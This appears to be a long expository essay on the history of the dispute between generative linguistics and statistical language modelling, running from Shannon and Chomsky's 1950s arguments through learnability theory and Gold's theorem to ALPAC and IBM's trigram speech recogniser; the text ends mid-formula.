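# How theoretical linguistics responded to the success of statistical language models

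## Generative grammar and language models: what the dispute is about

Generative linguistics is a tradition that the American linguist Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s. Its practitioners describe a language as a formal system of rules in the speaker's mind, and they have generally held that children can acquire such a system only because part of it is inborn. From the start they argued against the idea that the grammar of a language could be derived from statistics over text. Language models are built on such statistics. They assign probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting the next word from the earlier ones. For decades these models were crude, and the generative argument looked safe. Large language models, trained on internet-scale text, now converse fluently, though no linguist wrote grammatical rules into them.

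Linguists and engineers disagree about what the success of language models means for linguistics. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics" because human language rests on a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures and needs little input to grow. Others think the models have made grammatical theory obsolete, since decades of work on rules produced no machine that could talk, and the machines that can talk were built without using that work. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say they often meet this second view among engineers, and they reject both views. They think the models learn real grammatical structure, and that without linguists' discoveries nobody would know what to look for in them.

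### What a language model computes

The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact, but using it requires estimating the probabilities. The obvious way is to count how often each word follows each string in a large body of text, but this fails quickly because most long strings never occur anywhere. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models* that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences.

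An n-gram model, or Markov model, gets round this by predicting each word from only the few words just before it. The simplest useful version, the bigram model, uses one. Jurafsky and Martin build one from 9,332 sentences that people put to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times there and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" given "I" is 0.33. For the sentence "I want English food", with a start and an end marker, the product is

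0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 ≈ 0.000031

The same table gives "I want Chinese food" a probability of about 0.00019, six times as high. Both sentences are grammatical, and the difference comes from what people in Berkeley wanted to eat. A sentence's probability depends on its grammar and on everything else that affects what people say, and much of the later argument is about whether anyone can separate the two.

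A minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not, can help separate the effect of grammar from that of topic. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". The context is identical, so a preference for "are" can hardly come from the topic. N-gram models can fail on such pairs because they use only a fixed number of preceding words. A bigram model predicts the verb from "cabinet", which is singular. A five-word window would include "keys", but not if a few more words separated it from the verb.

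A neural language model computes probabilities with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, rather than a table of counts. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Words with similar uses end up with similar internal representations, which lets the model give sensible probabilities to sequences that never occurred in its training text. The transformer, today's usual design, can use thousands of earlier words at once.

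### What a generative grammar is

Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defined a generative grammar as a system of explicit rules that assigns structural descriptions to sentences. In a toy version, a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a verb phrase may contain a noun phrase, and a noun phrase may contain a clause beginning with "that", which has its own verb phrase. These rules can apply repeatedly, so they generate phrases like "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", with no limit on length. "Generative" is a term from logic and is unrelated to generative AI. Chomsky added that such a grammar does not model how a speaker produces a sentence.

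For generative linguists, the structures of sentences matter as much as the strings of words. "The boy saw the man with binoculars" has two meanings, because "with binoculars" can describe the man or the seeing. A grammar gives the sentence a structure for each meaning, whereas a language model gives it a single probability. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski, Yankama and Chomsky, 2011) uses the example "The senator called the donor from Texas", which can mean that the donor was from Texas or that the call was, but not that the senator was. English speakers know this without being taught, and generative linguists want to explain facts like this.

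Generative grammars describe competence, meaning what a speaker knows of the language, rather than performance, what the speaker actually says and understands. One of Chomsky's examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". People avoid such sentences, but the rule that permits "I called the man up" also permits this one, so Chomsky counts it as grammatical and explains why it sounds so bad by factors such as limited memory.

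Almost all linguists are willing to ignore slips of the tongue, but ignoring the limits of memory is more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) gives an example. The linguist Fred Karlsson searched texts for clauses that interrupt clauses that interrupt other clauses, as in "Vehicles that engineers who car companies trust build crash every day". He found that they were extremely rare and found no genuine case one level deeper, so he proposed that the grammar allows nothing deeper. The standard generative answer is that the grammar has no such limit and that the limit comes from speakers' memory. No amount of recorded speech can decide between these views, which is a reason for caution when someone offers a model of recorded text as a model of grammar.

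### Why part of grammar might be inborn

Poverty of the stimulus is the argument that children know more about grammar than their input could teach them, so some of that knowledge must be inborn. Dupre's *Innateness and Language* gives the best-known example. A child hears "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?". Two rules fit this pair. One moves the first "is" to the front, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. They give different results only on longer sentences such as "The man who is tall is in the room". The first rule turns this into "Is the man who tall is in the room?", and the second gives the correct "Is the man who is tall in the room?". Chomsky asserted that a person might live a long time without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is right. He also thought the first rule was simpler, since applying it requires only going through the words in order. Yet children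 do not make the mistake that the first rule would produce.

Critics have challenged the premises individually. Pereira's *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000) cites Geoffrey Pullum's finding that the supposedly missing sentences occur fairly often. Berwick and colleagues reply that the argument was always about meaning as well as word order. "Can eagles that fly eat?" can only mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?", not "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although the second is also a sensible question. Even if a learner produced all the right strings, the missing meaning would still need explaining.

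The last step, from "something is inborn" to "something specific to language is inborn", is harder. Everyone in this debate accepts that any learner needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. The child who moves the right "is" without having heard a sentence that settles which rule is correct has such a bias, and so does every neural network. Pereira grants that a learner must have constraints, but objects that it does not follow that they evolved for language. Generative linguists hold that some of them did, and call these inborn, language-specific constraints Universal Grammar. One candidate is the constraint that stops speakers from turning "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into the question "What will Selim sell his car and?". Children hear plenty of questions but, on the usual assumption, get no reliable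 information about which ones are impossible. According to Dupre, constraints of this kind show up in every language that linguists have examined.

Universal Grammar is also supposed to explain why children arrive at the grammars they do, a goal called explanatory adequacy. English puts the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after. Correct grammars of the two languages would record this difference, but an explanation also has to cover how a child gets to one or the other. In the 1980s, generative linguists proposed an inborn switch, or "parameter", that a handful of sentences would set. Turning that idea into a working learning procedure proved much harder than expected. Ramchand (2025), herself a generative linguist, writes in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?* that the field has "not really made good on its own goals" here.

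Inborn switches must also have evolved, and language is so recent that they had little time to do so. This problem was one motive for Minimalism, Chomsky's research programme since the 1990s, which tries to reduce grammar to very few operations, chiefly Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. Universal Grammar therefore contains much less than it did in 1965, and evidence against an early version may not count against the current one.

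### The other traditions

Generative linguistics is wider than Chomsky's own work. Ramchand mentions two branches, Lexical Functional Grammar and Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar, whose researchers have long worked closely with computational linguists. In *Generative Interactions*, Wiltschko (2025) insists that a generativist need not be a minimalist.

The main current alternative to generative grammar is usage-based linguistics, a family of approaches that explain grammar as the product of general learning from the language people hear and use. Adele Goldberg's construction grammar treats the pattern of verb, recipient and thing in "Joe kicked Bill the ball" as a template with its own meaning, roughly that someone causes someone to receive something. On this account, the template lets "kick" describe a transfer. In Michael Tomasello's version, children need many inborn abilities, including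 finding patterns and reading other people's intentions, but none specific to language.

Generative grammar displaced American structuralism, which from the 1920s to the 1950s tried to work out the structure of languages from recorded speech and writing. Its most mathematical figure, Chomsky's teacher Zellig Harris, studied distribution, that is, which words occur with which others. Pereira summarises Harris's mature programme in four parts. First, each word requires certain classes of other words, as "sleeps" needs something that sleeps. Second, each word has a fairly stable likelihood of occurring with particular partners, so "drink" goes with "water" more readily than with "gravel". Third, highly predictable material can drop out, as the second "plays" does in "Ann plays the piano and Bill the violin". Finally, speakers must put these dependencies in a linear order, because speech comes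 one word at a time.

This is very close to the thinking behind a statistical language model, but Harris proposed no mechanism by which a learner could pick up all these likelihoods from the limited language around them. Pereira thinks this gap gave Chomsky his opening. Chomsky wrote in 1965 that a speaker's knowledge was not "extractable from data by inductive procedures of any known sort". He was talking about the linguist's methods, and "of any known sort" limits the claim to procedures known at the time.

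### Three kinds of claim

Critics of statistical models have made claims of three kinds, often in the same breath.

Capability claims are about what statistical models can do. Futrell and Mahowald quote a 2015 review by Martin Everaert and colleagues, who argued that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless somebody built formal structure into them. Anyone can test this claim on a model that lacks such structure.

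Learnability claims are about what a learner can get from data, and the central one is the poverty of the stimulus. Large language models bear on this claim because they start without language-specific knowledge or biases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* describes the core idea. But they train on far more text than any child hears, so a fluent chatbot is weak evidence about children, and a fair test has to limit the training data.

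Relevance claims are about whether language models are evidence about human language at all. One version compares the models to submarines, which teach a student of fish very little. A subtler version compares them to epicycles, the circles upon circles in Ptolemy's astronomy, which could be made to match any planetary path and so revealed nothing about why planets move. On this view, if a network is flexible enough to learn anything, the fact that it learns English doesn't explain anything about human language. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists already infer competence from people's behaviour, namely their judgements of sentences, and can do the same with models.

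The distinction matters because tests can refute capability and learnability claims, while a relevance claim is mostly about what should count as an explanation, which no benchmark score will settle. Relevance claims do often rely on a testable premise, however. Many critics add that the models would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. An impossible language has rules that no human language is thought able to have, such as forming questions by reversing all the words. Researchers can test this prediction by training models on such languages.

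Not every claim that language models are irrelevant to linguistics is a retreat from a failed claim about what the models can do, though some may be. Chomsky wrote in 1965, when no machine could hold a conversation, that observed use of language may provide evidence about the mind but "surely cannot constitute the actual subject matter of linguistics". To find out whether a linguist has changed position, one has to compare earlier and later claims of the same kind, either about relevance or about capability.

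### Timeline

- 1948: Claude Shannon founds information theory and approximates English with letter and word statistics.
- 1951: Zellig Harris publishes *Methods in Structural Linguistics*.
- 1957: Chomsky publishes *Syntactic Structures*, with its argument against statistical models of grammar.
- 1965: Chomsky publishes *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*.
- 1986: David Rumelhart and James McClelland publish a neural network that learns English past tenses.
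- 1990: Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM publish a statistical method for machine translation.
- 2016: Tal Linzen and colleagues test neural networks on subject–verb agreement.
- 2017: Researchers at Google introduce the transformer.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Steven Piantadosi argues that language models refute Chomsky's approach; Chomsky and two co-authors attack ChatGPT in *The New York Times*.
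- 2026: *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints Futrell and Mahowald's article with commentaries and a reply.

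## Mathematical arguments that statistics could not capture grammar

The case against statistical models of grammar began with two arguments by Chomsky, in 1956 and 1957, about what such models could do. Two arguments about learnability followed in the 1960s. One counted the parameters a child would have to estimate, and the other concerned what a learner can learn from correct sentences alone. Most of the mathematics is sound. Later critics disputed the step from the mathematics to a conclusion about "statistics", which in the 1950s meant little more than a table of word counts.

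### Shannon's approximations to English

The models Chomsky had in mind came from Claude Shannon, who in 1948 produced imitation English by drawing letters or words at random, with probabilities that matched real text. *Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963) reprints a series of these samples. When Shannon drew each word independently, he got a jumble that begins "representing and speedily is an good apt". When he let each word depend on the one before, stretches of the text began to sound right, such as "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Miller, a psychologist, had gone further with a colleague in 1950 and let each word depend on the previous four, which gave "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms where they have".

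Longer contexts improve a statistical model's output, and some people hoped that with a long enough context the output would converge on the sentences of English. Chomsky rejected this in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956). He argued that as the context grows, the model excludes more and more grammatical sentences as too improbable, while still allowing vast numbers of ungrammatical strings.

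### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, made the point with two strings that became the most famous examples in linguistics:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

The argument has four steps:

1. Neither string, nor any part of either, has ever occurred in English discourse.
2. Any statistical model must therefore treat the two as equally remote from English.
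3. Speakers treat them very differently. They read the first with normal sentence intonation and remember it easily, and they read the second like a list of unrelated words.
4. So whatever speakers know when they recognise a grammatical sentence, it is not a statistical approximation to English.

The first step is not quite true. In *The counterrevolutionary*, a hostile essay on Chomsky's early work, Kornai found "colorless green" on Google Books in a mining journal of 1887, "ideas sleep" in a book of 1868 and "sleep furiously" in one of 1932. This hardly matters, because Chomsky could have picked other words. He also gave the frame "I saw a fragile ___", where a speaker may never have encountered either "whale" or "of", yet only "whale" is grammatical.

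The argument fails at its second step, which rests on the unstated premise that a model must give probability zero to whatever it has not seen. Pereira points out that this holds only if the model's probabilities are simply the observed frequencies. In 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*, I. J. Good had already published a better method, due partly to Alan Turing, that sets aside some probability for unseen events. It estimates how much to set aside from the number of events seen exactly once. If 300 of 1,000 recorded word pairs occurred only once, the chance that the next pair will be new is about 30 per cent. Methods of this kind are called smoothing.

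Smoothing alone does not separate the two strings, though. If all unseen pairs share the reserve equally, "green ideas" and "ideas green" get about the same small probability. A model also has to treat words as alike when people use them alike, so that counts for "red plans" can affect the probability of "green ideas". Pereira's model does this with hidden classes:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | c), summed over all classes c

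Here x is a word, y is the next word, and c is one of a small number of classes. Suppose, for illustration, that after "green" a class of noun-like words has probability 0.6, and that "ideas" accounts for one in a thousand words of that class. That class then contributes 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 to the probability of "ideas", whether or not anyone has ever written "green ideas". After "ideas", the class that contains "green" might have a probability of only 0.02. If "green" also accounts for one in a thousand words of its class, the contribution is 0.00002, thirty times less. Nobody labels the nouns in advance, and training adjusts the classes to make the text as probable as possible. The model is also much smaller than a table of word pairs. For 10,000 words the table has 100 million entries, while 16 classes need about 320,000 numbers.

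Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text and multiplied out the probabilities of both strings:

P(Colorless green ideas sleep furiously) / P(Furiously sleep ideas green colorless) ≈ 2 × 10⁵

The model made the grammatical order about 200,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, even though it was a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. Leaving the first word aside, that is an average factor of about 21 at each of the four transitions between words.

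Chomsky had considered word classes in a footnote, where he wrote that he would not care to call a subtler relation between statistics and syntax "unthinkable", but that every proposal he knew had obvious flaws. He objected that a speaker can put more adjectives before "house" than anybody has before, and so produce a new but grammatical sequence of classes. A model like Pereira's can handle this, because each step from one adjective to another is common. His other example, "the man who ... are here", is harder for such a model. If the phrase in the gap is long enough, every short stretch of the string is grammatical but the whole is not, so a model that uses only the last few words or classes will miss the error.

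Kornai thinks Chomsky was "within an inch" of the hidden Markov model, in which each word depends on an unseen category and each category on the one before. The footnote suggests that he saw something like it and rejected it. He was less dismissive of statistics than his reputation suggests. Yang (2008) quotes Chomsky's 1955 manuscript, in which he allowed that statistical considerations might prove relevant even to the absolute distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical strings. By 1969 his view had hardened, and Manning's *Probabilistic Syntax* (2002) quotes him calling the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, "under any known interpretation of this term".

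### Testing all 120 orders of the five words

One pair of strings proves little. A smoothed model gives every string some probability, so it can rank strings but does not by itself separate sentences from non-sentences. Chomsky's broader claim was that if all strings of a given length were ranked by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list.

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) defend generative grammar in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, but they concede at the outset that Chomsky's 1957 argument fails for the two strings it used. In their trigram model, where each word depends on the previous two, the original string is about 38 times more probable than the reversed one.

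Their target was a proposal by Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin. The three had noticed that people's judgements of sentences come in degrees, as probabilities do, which a grammar with only two categories does not predict. They machine-translated 500 English sentences into each of four languages and back, which damaged many of them, and asked people to rate the results. A trigram model's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.41, and those of a recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, at 0.53.

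Sprouse and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on the British National Corpus, 100 million words of British English, and scored each sentence as

(log P(sentence) − log P(its words taken separately)) / length

so that neither long sentences nor rare words would count against it. They used sentences that matter to linguists: 150 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, 230 sentence types from a syntax textbook by David Adger, and all 120 orders of Chomsky's five words. For the 120 orders they showed people two at a time, in all 7,140 combinations, and turned the choices into scores with the Elo system that ranks chess players. People preferred three of the other orders to Chomsky's sentence, among them "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

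| | Journal pairs | Textbook | 120 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings that the models' scores explain | 13–15% | 27–31% | 10–20% |
| The same, with the models' scores cut into two categories | 14–18% | 26–29% | not tested |
| Variation that the linguists' own two categories explain | 61% | 75% | not tested |
| Comparisons that the models order wrongly | 23–24% | 12–15% | 35% (trigram), 12% (neural) |

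These numbers contradict Chomsky's claim that probability and grammaticality have no particular relation, but the relation is loose. The trigram model gets the famous pair right but more than a third of the comparisons among the 120 orders wrong.

The comparison with the linguists' categories is less fair than it looks. The 61 per cent for the journal sentences comes from the asterisks and question marks that linguists printed beside their own examples, and Sprouse and colleagues admit that using these marks to predict judgements is a bit circular. No single formal grammar reproduces all those marks. For the last row, they kept only the pairs where ordinary speakers agreed with the linguist, so the linguists' score there had to be perfect.

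Their defence of a grammar that classes sentences only as grammatical or ungrammatical does not depend on these numbers. They hold that degrees of acceptability come from other parts of the mind, such as memory and knowledge of the world, and they point to sentences whose acceptability and grammaticality differ. A well-known example is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. They also wrote that it would be "a major result for the field" if neural networks could learn the remaining phenomena without becoming implementations of existing syntactic theories.

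### Nested dependencies and finite-state machines

Chomsky's proof about finite-state machines has lasted much better. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states and produces one word each time it moves between states. Its only memory is its current state. One of Chomsky's example machines produces only "the man comes" and "the men come". It has to be in different states after "man" and after "men", because otherwise it could produce "the man come".

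English has words that need a partner later on. "If" goes with "then" and "either" goes with "or", and each construction can contain the other:

- If either the bank lends or the buyer pays, then the sale goes through.
- Either if the bank lends then the buyer pays, or the sale falls through.

After "if either", a finite-state machine still has to produce "or" and then "then". After "either if", it has to produce them in the opposite order. It therefore needs a different state for each of these openings, and for "if if" and "either either", four in all. With n opening words there are 2ⁿ possible sequences, so a machine needs 1,024 states for ten words and more than a million for twenty. For any machine, there is some n for which 2ⁿ is larger than its number of states. Two different openings of that length must leave it in the same state, so any ending it can produce after one it can also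 produce after the other. It then either produces strings that pair an "if" with an "or", or fails to produce some grammatical sentences. So no finite-state machine produces all the sentences of English and nothing else. An n-gram model is a finite-state machine with one state for each possible string of preceding words, so the result applies to n-gram models of every length.

The proof assumes that nesting has no limit. Chomsky conceded that it would fail if sentence length were capped, since a list of sentences is a finite-state grammar, but he thought such a grammar would be too complex to be useful. This argument from simplicity is much weaker than a proof. By the reasoning above, three levels of nesting require only eight states.

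The result also does not count against a statistical model of the speaker. People have bounded memories, and Miller and Chomsky wrote that no device with a bounded memory can produce all and only the grammatical sentences of a language, "man presumably included". A language model that loses track of the tenth nested clause fails where people also fail. Kornai charges that Chomsky extended the distinction between competence and performance to cover such sentences just to protect the proof. That may have been his motive, but the distinction could still be sound.

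The result does not apply to machines with more memory. Sprouse and colleagues, who see no point in exploring n-gram models further, note that an idealised recurrent network can in principle compute anything a computer can, so it could represent any human grammar. This does not show that a real network would learn such a grammar from text.

### Grammars with probabilities

The most direct way around the proof is to assign probabilities to the rules of a grammar instead of to sequences of words. For example, a grammar might have one rule that rewrites a sentence as "if [sentence] then [sentence]" and another that rewrites it as "either [sentence] or [sentence]", each applied one time in a hundred. This grammar matches the word pairs correctly at every depth, because a single rule supplies both words. It also makes deep nesting rare, because each level multiplies the probability by a hundredth.

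The philosopher Suppes was an early advocate of probabilistic grammars. In *Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Languages* (1970), he complained that some linguists assumed that anyone who used probabilities was committed to finite Markov models. In his grammars, the choice of a word can depend on words any distance back. He proposed choosing between rival grammars by how well they predict the frequencies of different structures in real speech. He thought this standard scientific test was better than linguists' vague appeals to simplicity.

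Suppes tested a probabilistic grammar on the speech of Adam, a boy of about 26 months whom the psychologist Roger Brown's team at Harvard had recorded for eight hours. He wrote seven rules for Adam's noun phrases and estimated their probabilities from 2,434 examples. A noun phrase became a single noun with probability 0.6391 and split into two noun phrases, as in "Adam hat" or "Daddy racket", with probability 0.1144. The predicted share of two-noun phrases was therefore 0.1144 × 0.6391 × 0.6391, or about 0.047, which is 114 phrases, but Adam produced 231. The prediction for single nouns was closer, at 1,556 against 1,445. Suppes said that the grammar failed by ordinary statistical standards, but it got the ranking of the common types nearly right. The test could also show where the grammar was wrong, which judging strings as grammatical or ungrammatical could not have done here.

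Suppes treated probabilities as an addition to the grammar. Kornai's *Probabilistic Grammars and Languages* shows that this view is too simple. In 1969 the computer scientist Clarence Ellis had proved that finite-state grammars with probabilities on their rules cannot produce some probability distributions, even when an ordinary finite-state grammar can generate the strings. Suppes dismissed the proof because Ellis had used irrational numbers as probabilities, and observed frequencies are always fractions. Kornai built an example that uses only fractions, with strings of one repeated letter. Finite-state grammars make such strings exponentially rarer as they get longer, so they cannot produce a distribution that behaves otherwise. The result matters little in practice, but it means that a theory of which strings are possible does not settle which probabilities are possible.

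In the 1990s, the computational linguist Abney argued in *Statistical Methods and Linguistics* that linguists needed probabilities for their own purposes. An ordinary grammar allows "John saw Mary" to be a phrase for the Mary associated with a kind of saw called a John saw, because "saw" is also a noun and names can modify nouns, as in "Gatling gun" and "Typhoid Mary". Abney found that ordinary sentences have hundreds of such readings, and that forbidding the silly ones always forbids some good sentence elsewhere. Giving each structural choice a weight makes it possible to pick the best reading without ruling out the others. He also thought that gradual changes in children's grammars and in whole languages, including their sounds, are hard to explain with rules that are simply on or off.

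Abney conceded that statistical methods probably have nothing to contribute to linguistics if it is only about an idealised adult speaker in a uniform community. But he complained that Chomsky had introduced this idealisation as a temporary convenience and that linguists had turned it into the goal.

Manning reviewed Chomsky's objections and concluded that none of them rules out probabilistic syntax. Two of the objections were that probabilities mix in facts about the world, as the restaurant counts from Berkeley do, and that they describe observed language and not the system in the mind. In response to the second objection, Manning argued that generative grammar was failing because its hypotheses were no longer tied to verifiable data, and that corpus linguists were failing because they studied only surface forms and ignored hidden structure. He wanted models that assign probabilities to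 that structure.

Geman and Johnson think that Chomsky's result about finite-state machines perhaps unintentionally discouraged research on all statistical methods, and that this led linguists to largely ignore probabilistic grammars.

### How many numbers a child could learn

Miller and Chomsky also argued that an n-gram model would have too many probabilities to learn. Their example is a sentence about some callers from California who hope to rent the listener's house. It begins "The people who called", and its seventeenth word, "are", has to agree with the second, "people". An n-gram model must look back at least 15 words to capture this. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁵ = 10⁴⁵ possible contexts, and the model has to estimate probabilities for each.

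They then made the task easier by supposing that the child learns sequences of word categories instead of words, and that only about four categories can follow at any point. That leaves 4¹⁵, or about 10⁹, possible sequences. Each would have to occur several times before anyone could estimate its probability, and they found it absurd that a child "learns the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood lasting only 10⁸ seconds". A hundred million seconds is a little over three years. Kornai retells the argument as a limit of 10⁹ sentences heard in twenty years, but the original compares the number of parameters with the number of seconds.

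The argument works against n-gram models, because nobody could fill a table of 15-word contexts. But a billion parameters no longer seems an absurd number. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, and some later models have more than a trillion. GPT-3 predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from up to 2,048 earlier ones, with a vocabulary of about 50,000. Formally, it is the kind of source that Miller and Chomsky described, and a table for it would need more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ rows.

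GPT-3 works because each of its parameters contributes to a huge number of predictions, rather than being a separate row in a table, so a single sentence provides evidence about all of them at once. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By Miller and Chomsky's reasoning, it would have needed to see every context several times. Pereira explained in 2000 why the number of parameters is a misleading measure of how much data a model needs. Learning is limited by how many distinctions a class of models can draw between possible samples, and a model with many parameters can draw surprisingly few if its training procedure constrains it.

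Miller and Chomsky were writing about children, however, and a child hears far fewer than 300 billion words. Kornai remarks that the poverty of the stimulus they described does not exist in machine learning, where text collections passed ten billion words long ago. This is true, but it does not solve the problem for children.

### Learning from correct sentences alone

In 1967 the mathematician E. Mark Gold asked what any learner, however clever, could achieve. According to Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, who surveyed the field that grew out of his paper, children's learning was part of his motivation but his aims were theoretical. In his model, a learner receives the sentences of a language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. Gold counted the learner as successful if,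 from some point on, its guesses were all the same and all correct, whether or not it knew it had reached that point.

Gold's theorem is that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. A toy example shows how the proof works. Let the first language contain only "ha", the second "ha" and "ha ha", the third those two and "ha ha ha", and so on, and let the infinite language contain every such string. An adversary repeats "ha" until the learner guesses the first language, which it must eventually do in case that is the right answer. The adversary then mixes in "ha ha" until the learner guesses the second language, and so on. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on the infinite language. A learner that guesses the infinite language early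 and keeps to that guess will get finite languages wrong.

Even the languages of finite-state machines form a class of this kind, so no learner can identify them all from correct sentences alone. Gold showed that far larger classes become learnable if the learner also receives incorrect strings labeled as incorrect.

Children get few such labels, and many cognitive scientists took the theorem as a mathematical version of the poverty of the stimulus. Johnson (2004) sets out their reasoning. Without corrections, something must keep the child from settling on a language that is too large. This constraint appears to be specific to language and cannot itself be learned, so it must be inborn. The theorem supports only the first step. It shows that a learner who succeeds with every order of presentation cannot have all those languages as candidates, but not that the restriction must be specific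 to language.

In Chomsky's theory of the 1980s, a finite set of inborn switches allows only a finite number of grammars. This would meet Gold's criterion for learnability, because a learner can always identify a language from a finite list of candidates. Pereira objects that a finite list is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. Some infinite classes of languages are learnable in the sense of modern learning theory, and some finite classes would take too much computation to search.

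Gold's adversary is also unlike any parent. In 1969 James Horning replaced it with a probabilistic grammar that produces sentences at random, and showed that a learner could then identify grammars of the type that Suppes used from correct sentences alone. His learner starts by giving simpler grammars a higher probability and updates these probabilities as sentences arrive. If a grammar predicts sentences that never appear, their absence counts as evidence against it. Suppose that one grammar allows only short laughs, and a larger one allows long laughs as well and uses them half the time. Each short laugh is then twice as probable under the smaller grammar, so twenty short laughs with no long ones shift the odds in its favour by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

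The same reasoning could apply to "What will Selim sell his car and?". If a grammar that allowed such questions predicted one in every thousand sentences, the chance of hearing none in 10,000 would be about one in 22,000, and a child might rule them out on that basis. But many good sentences are also rare, and a learner that counts every absence as evidence will rule out some of those too, unless it groups them with more common sentences of the same type. What counts as the same type depends on the learner's inductive bias, and generative linguists will want to include Universal Grammar in that bias. Horning's learner, though, had only a general preference for simplicity.

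Horning's result also guarantees only that learning eventually succeeds. Pereira notes that it does not relate how many sentences a learner has seen to how well the learner will generalise. Pinker, in *Formal models of language learning*, listed six conditions that a theory of children's learning has to meet, among them that it work with the speech children actually hear and match the stages they go through. He thought no existing theory addressed all six, and Horning's did not. According to Pereira, people who worked on language acquisition seem to have ignored Horning's result.

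## Speech recognition and translation without linguistic theory

While theorists argued about what a learner could in principle extract from text, engineers were trying to build machines that could translate and take dictation. Many of these engineers expected to need linguists' grammars, but by 2010 the dominant systems owed very little to linguistic theory. Linguists disagreed about whether that mattered to their field.

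### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that turned simple, hand-picked Russian sentences into English ones such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil". Over the next decade the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, and in 1964 it set up an advisory committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories to judge the results.

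ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of one. One program's translation of a list of plants began "wheat, peas, onion/bow, the pine tree", because Russian has a single word for onion and bow and the program printed both meanings for the reader to choose between. People who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension. Editors could correct the output, but the edited translations cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for a human translator on contract.

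The committee concluded from the first failure of hand-written rules that the field needed more linguistic theory. It did not blame current linguistics, because it thought the early projects had relied on the theory of about 1950. It also thought their poor results had helped to turn linguists away from that theory just as Chomsky was changing the field. It wanted the government to support linguistics "as science", whatever the subject contributed to translation, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics.

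In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer, the linguist Mark Liberman writes that the committee's findings "torpedoed" American funding for machine translation. Pierce then attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter, arguing that a machine could not transcribe general speech unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker does. According to Liberman, most American companies and universities either left the field or restricted themselves to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from one speaker.

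### IBM's speech recogniser

IBM started a speech group in 1972, partly because it worried that customers would run out of uses for faster computers. Jelinek took charge of it that summer. As Jelinek (2009) recounts in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, he had sat in on Chomsky's lectures as a student and had wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser made him finish his doctorate in information theory first. His group treated speech as a message that reaches the listener through a noisy channel, and the machine had to find

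the word string W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

where A is the recorded sound. The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say W at all. "Their house" and "there house" sound the same, so the acoustic model cannot choose between them, but the language model can.

The group first worked with sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". Its rivals were in a six-year project that the US defence research agency ARPA began in 1971, and most of them used templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought the best entry was clearly Dragon, a system by two graduate students that used hidden Markov models, but the system that met ARPA's formal target was Harpy, which relied on hand-written knowledge.

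Around 1978 IBM moved to real sentences from its own office correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Jelinek's team assumed that the right language model would have something to do with English grammar, but nobody produced one that worked, so they used trigrams. Many word triples in the test speech never occurred in the training text, so the team smoothed its counts by mixing three estimates:

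P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = λ₃ × trigram frequency + λ₂ × bigram frequency + λ₁ × frequency of w₃ alone

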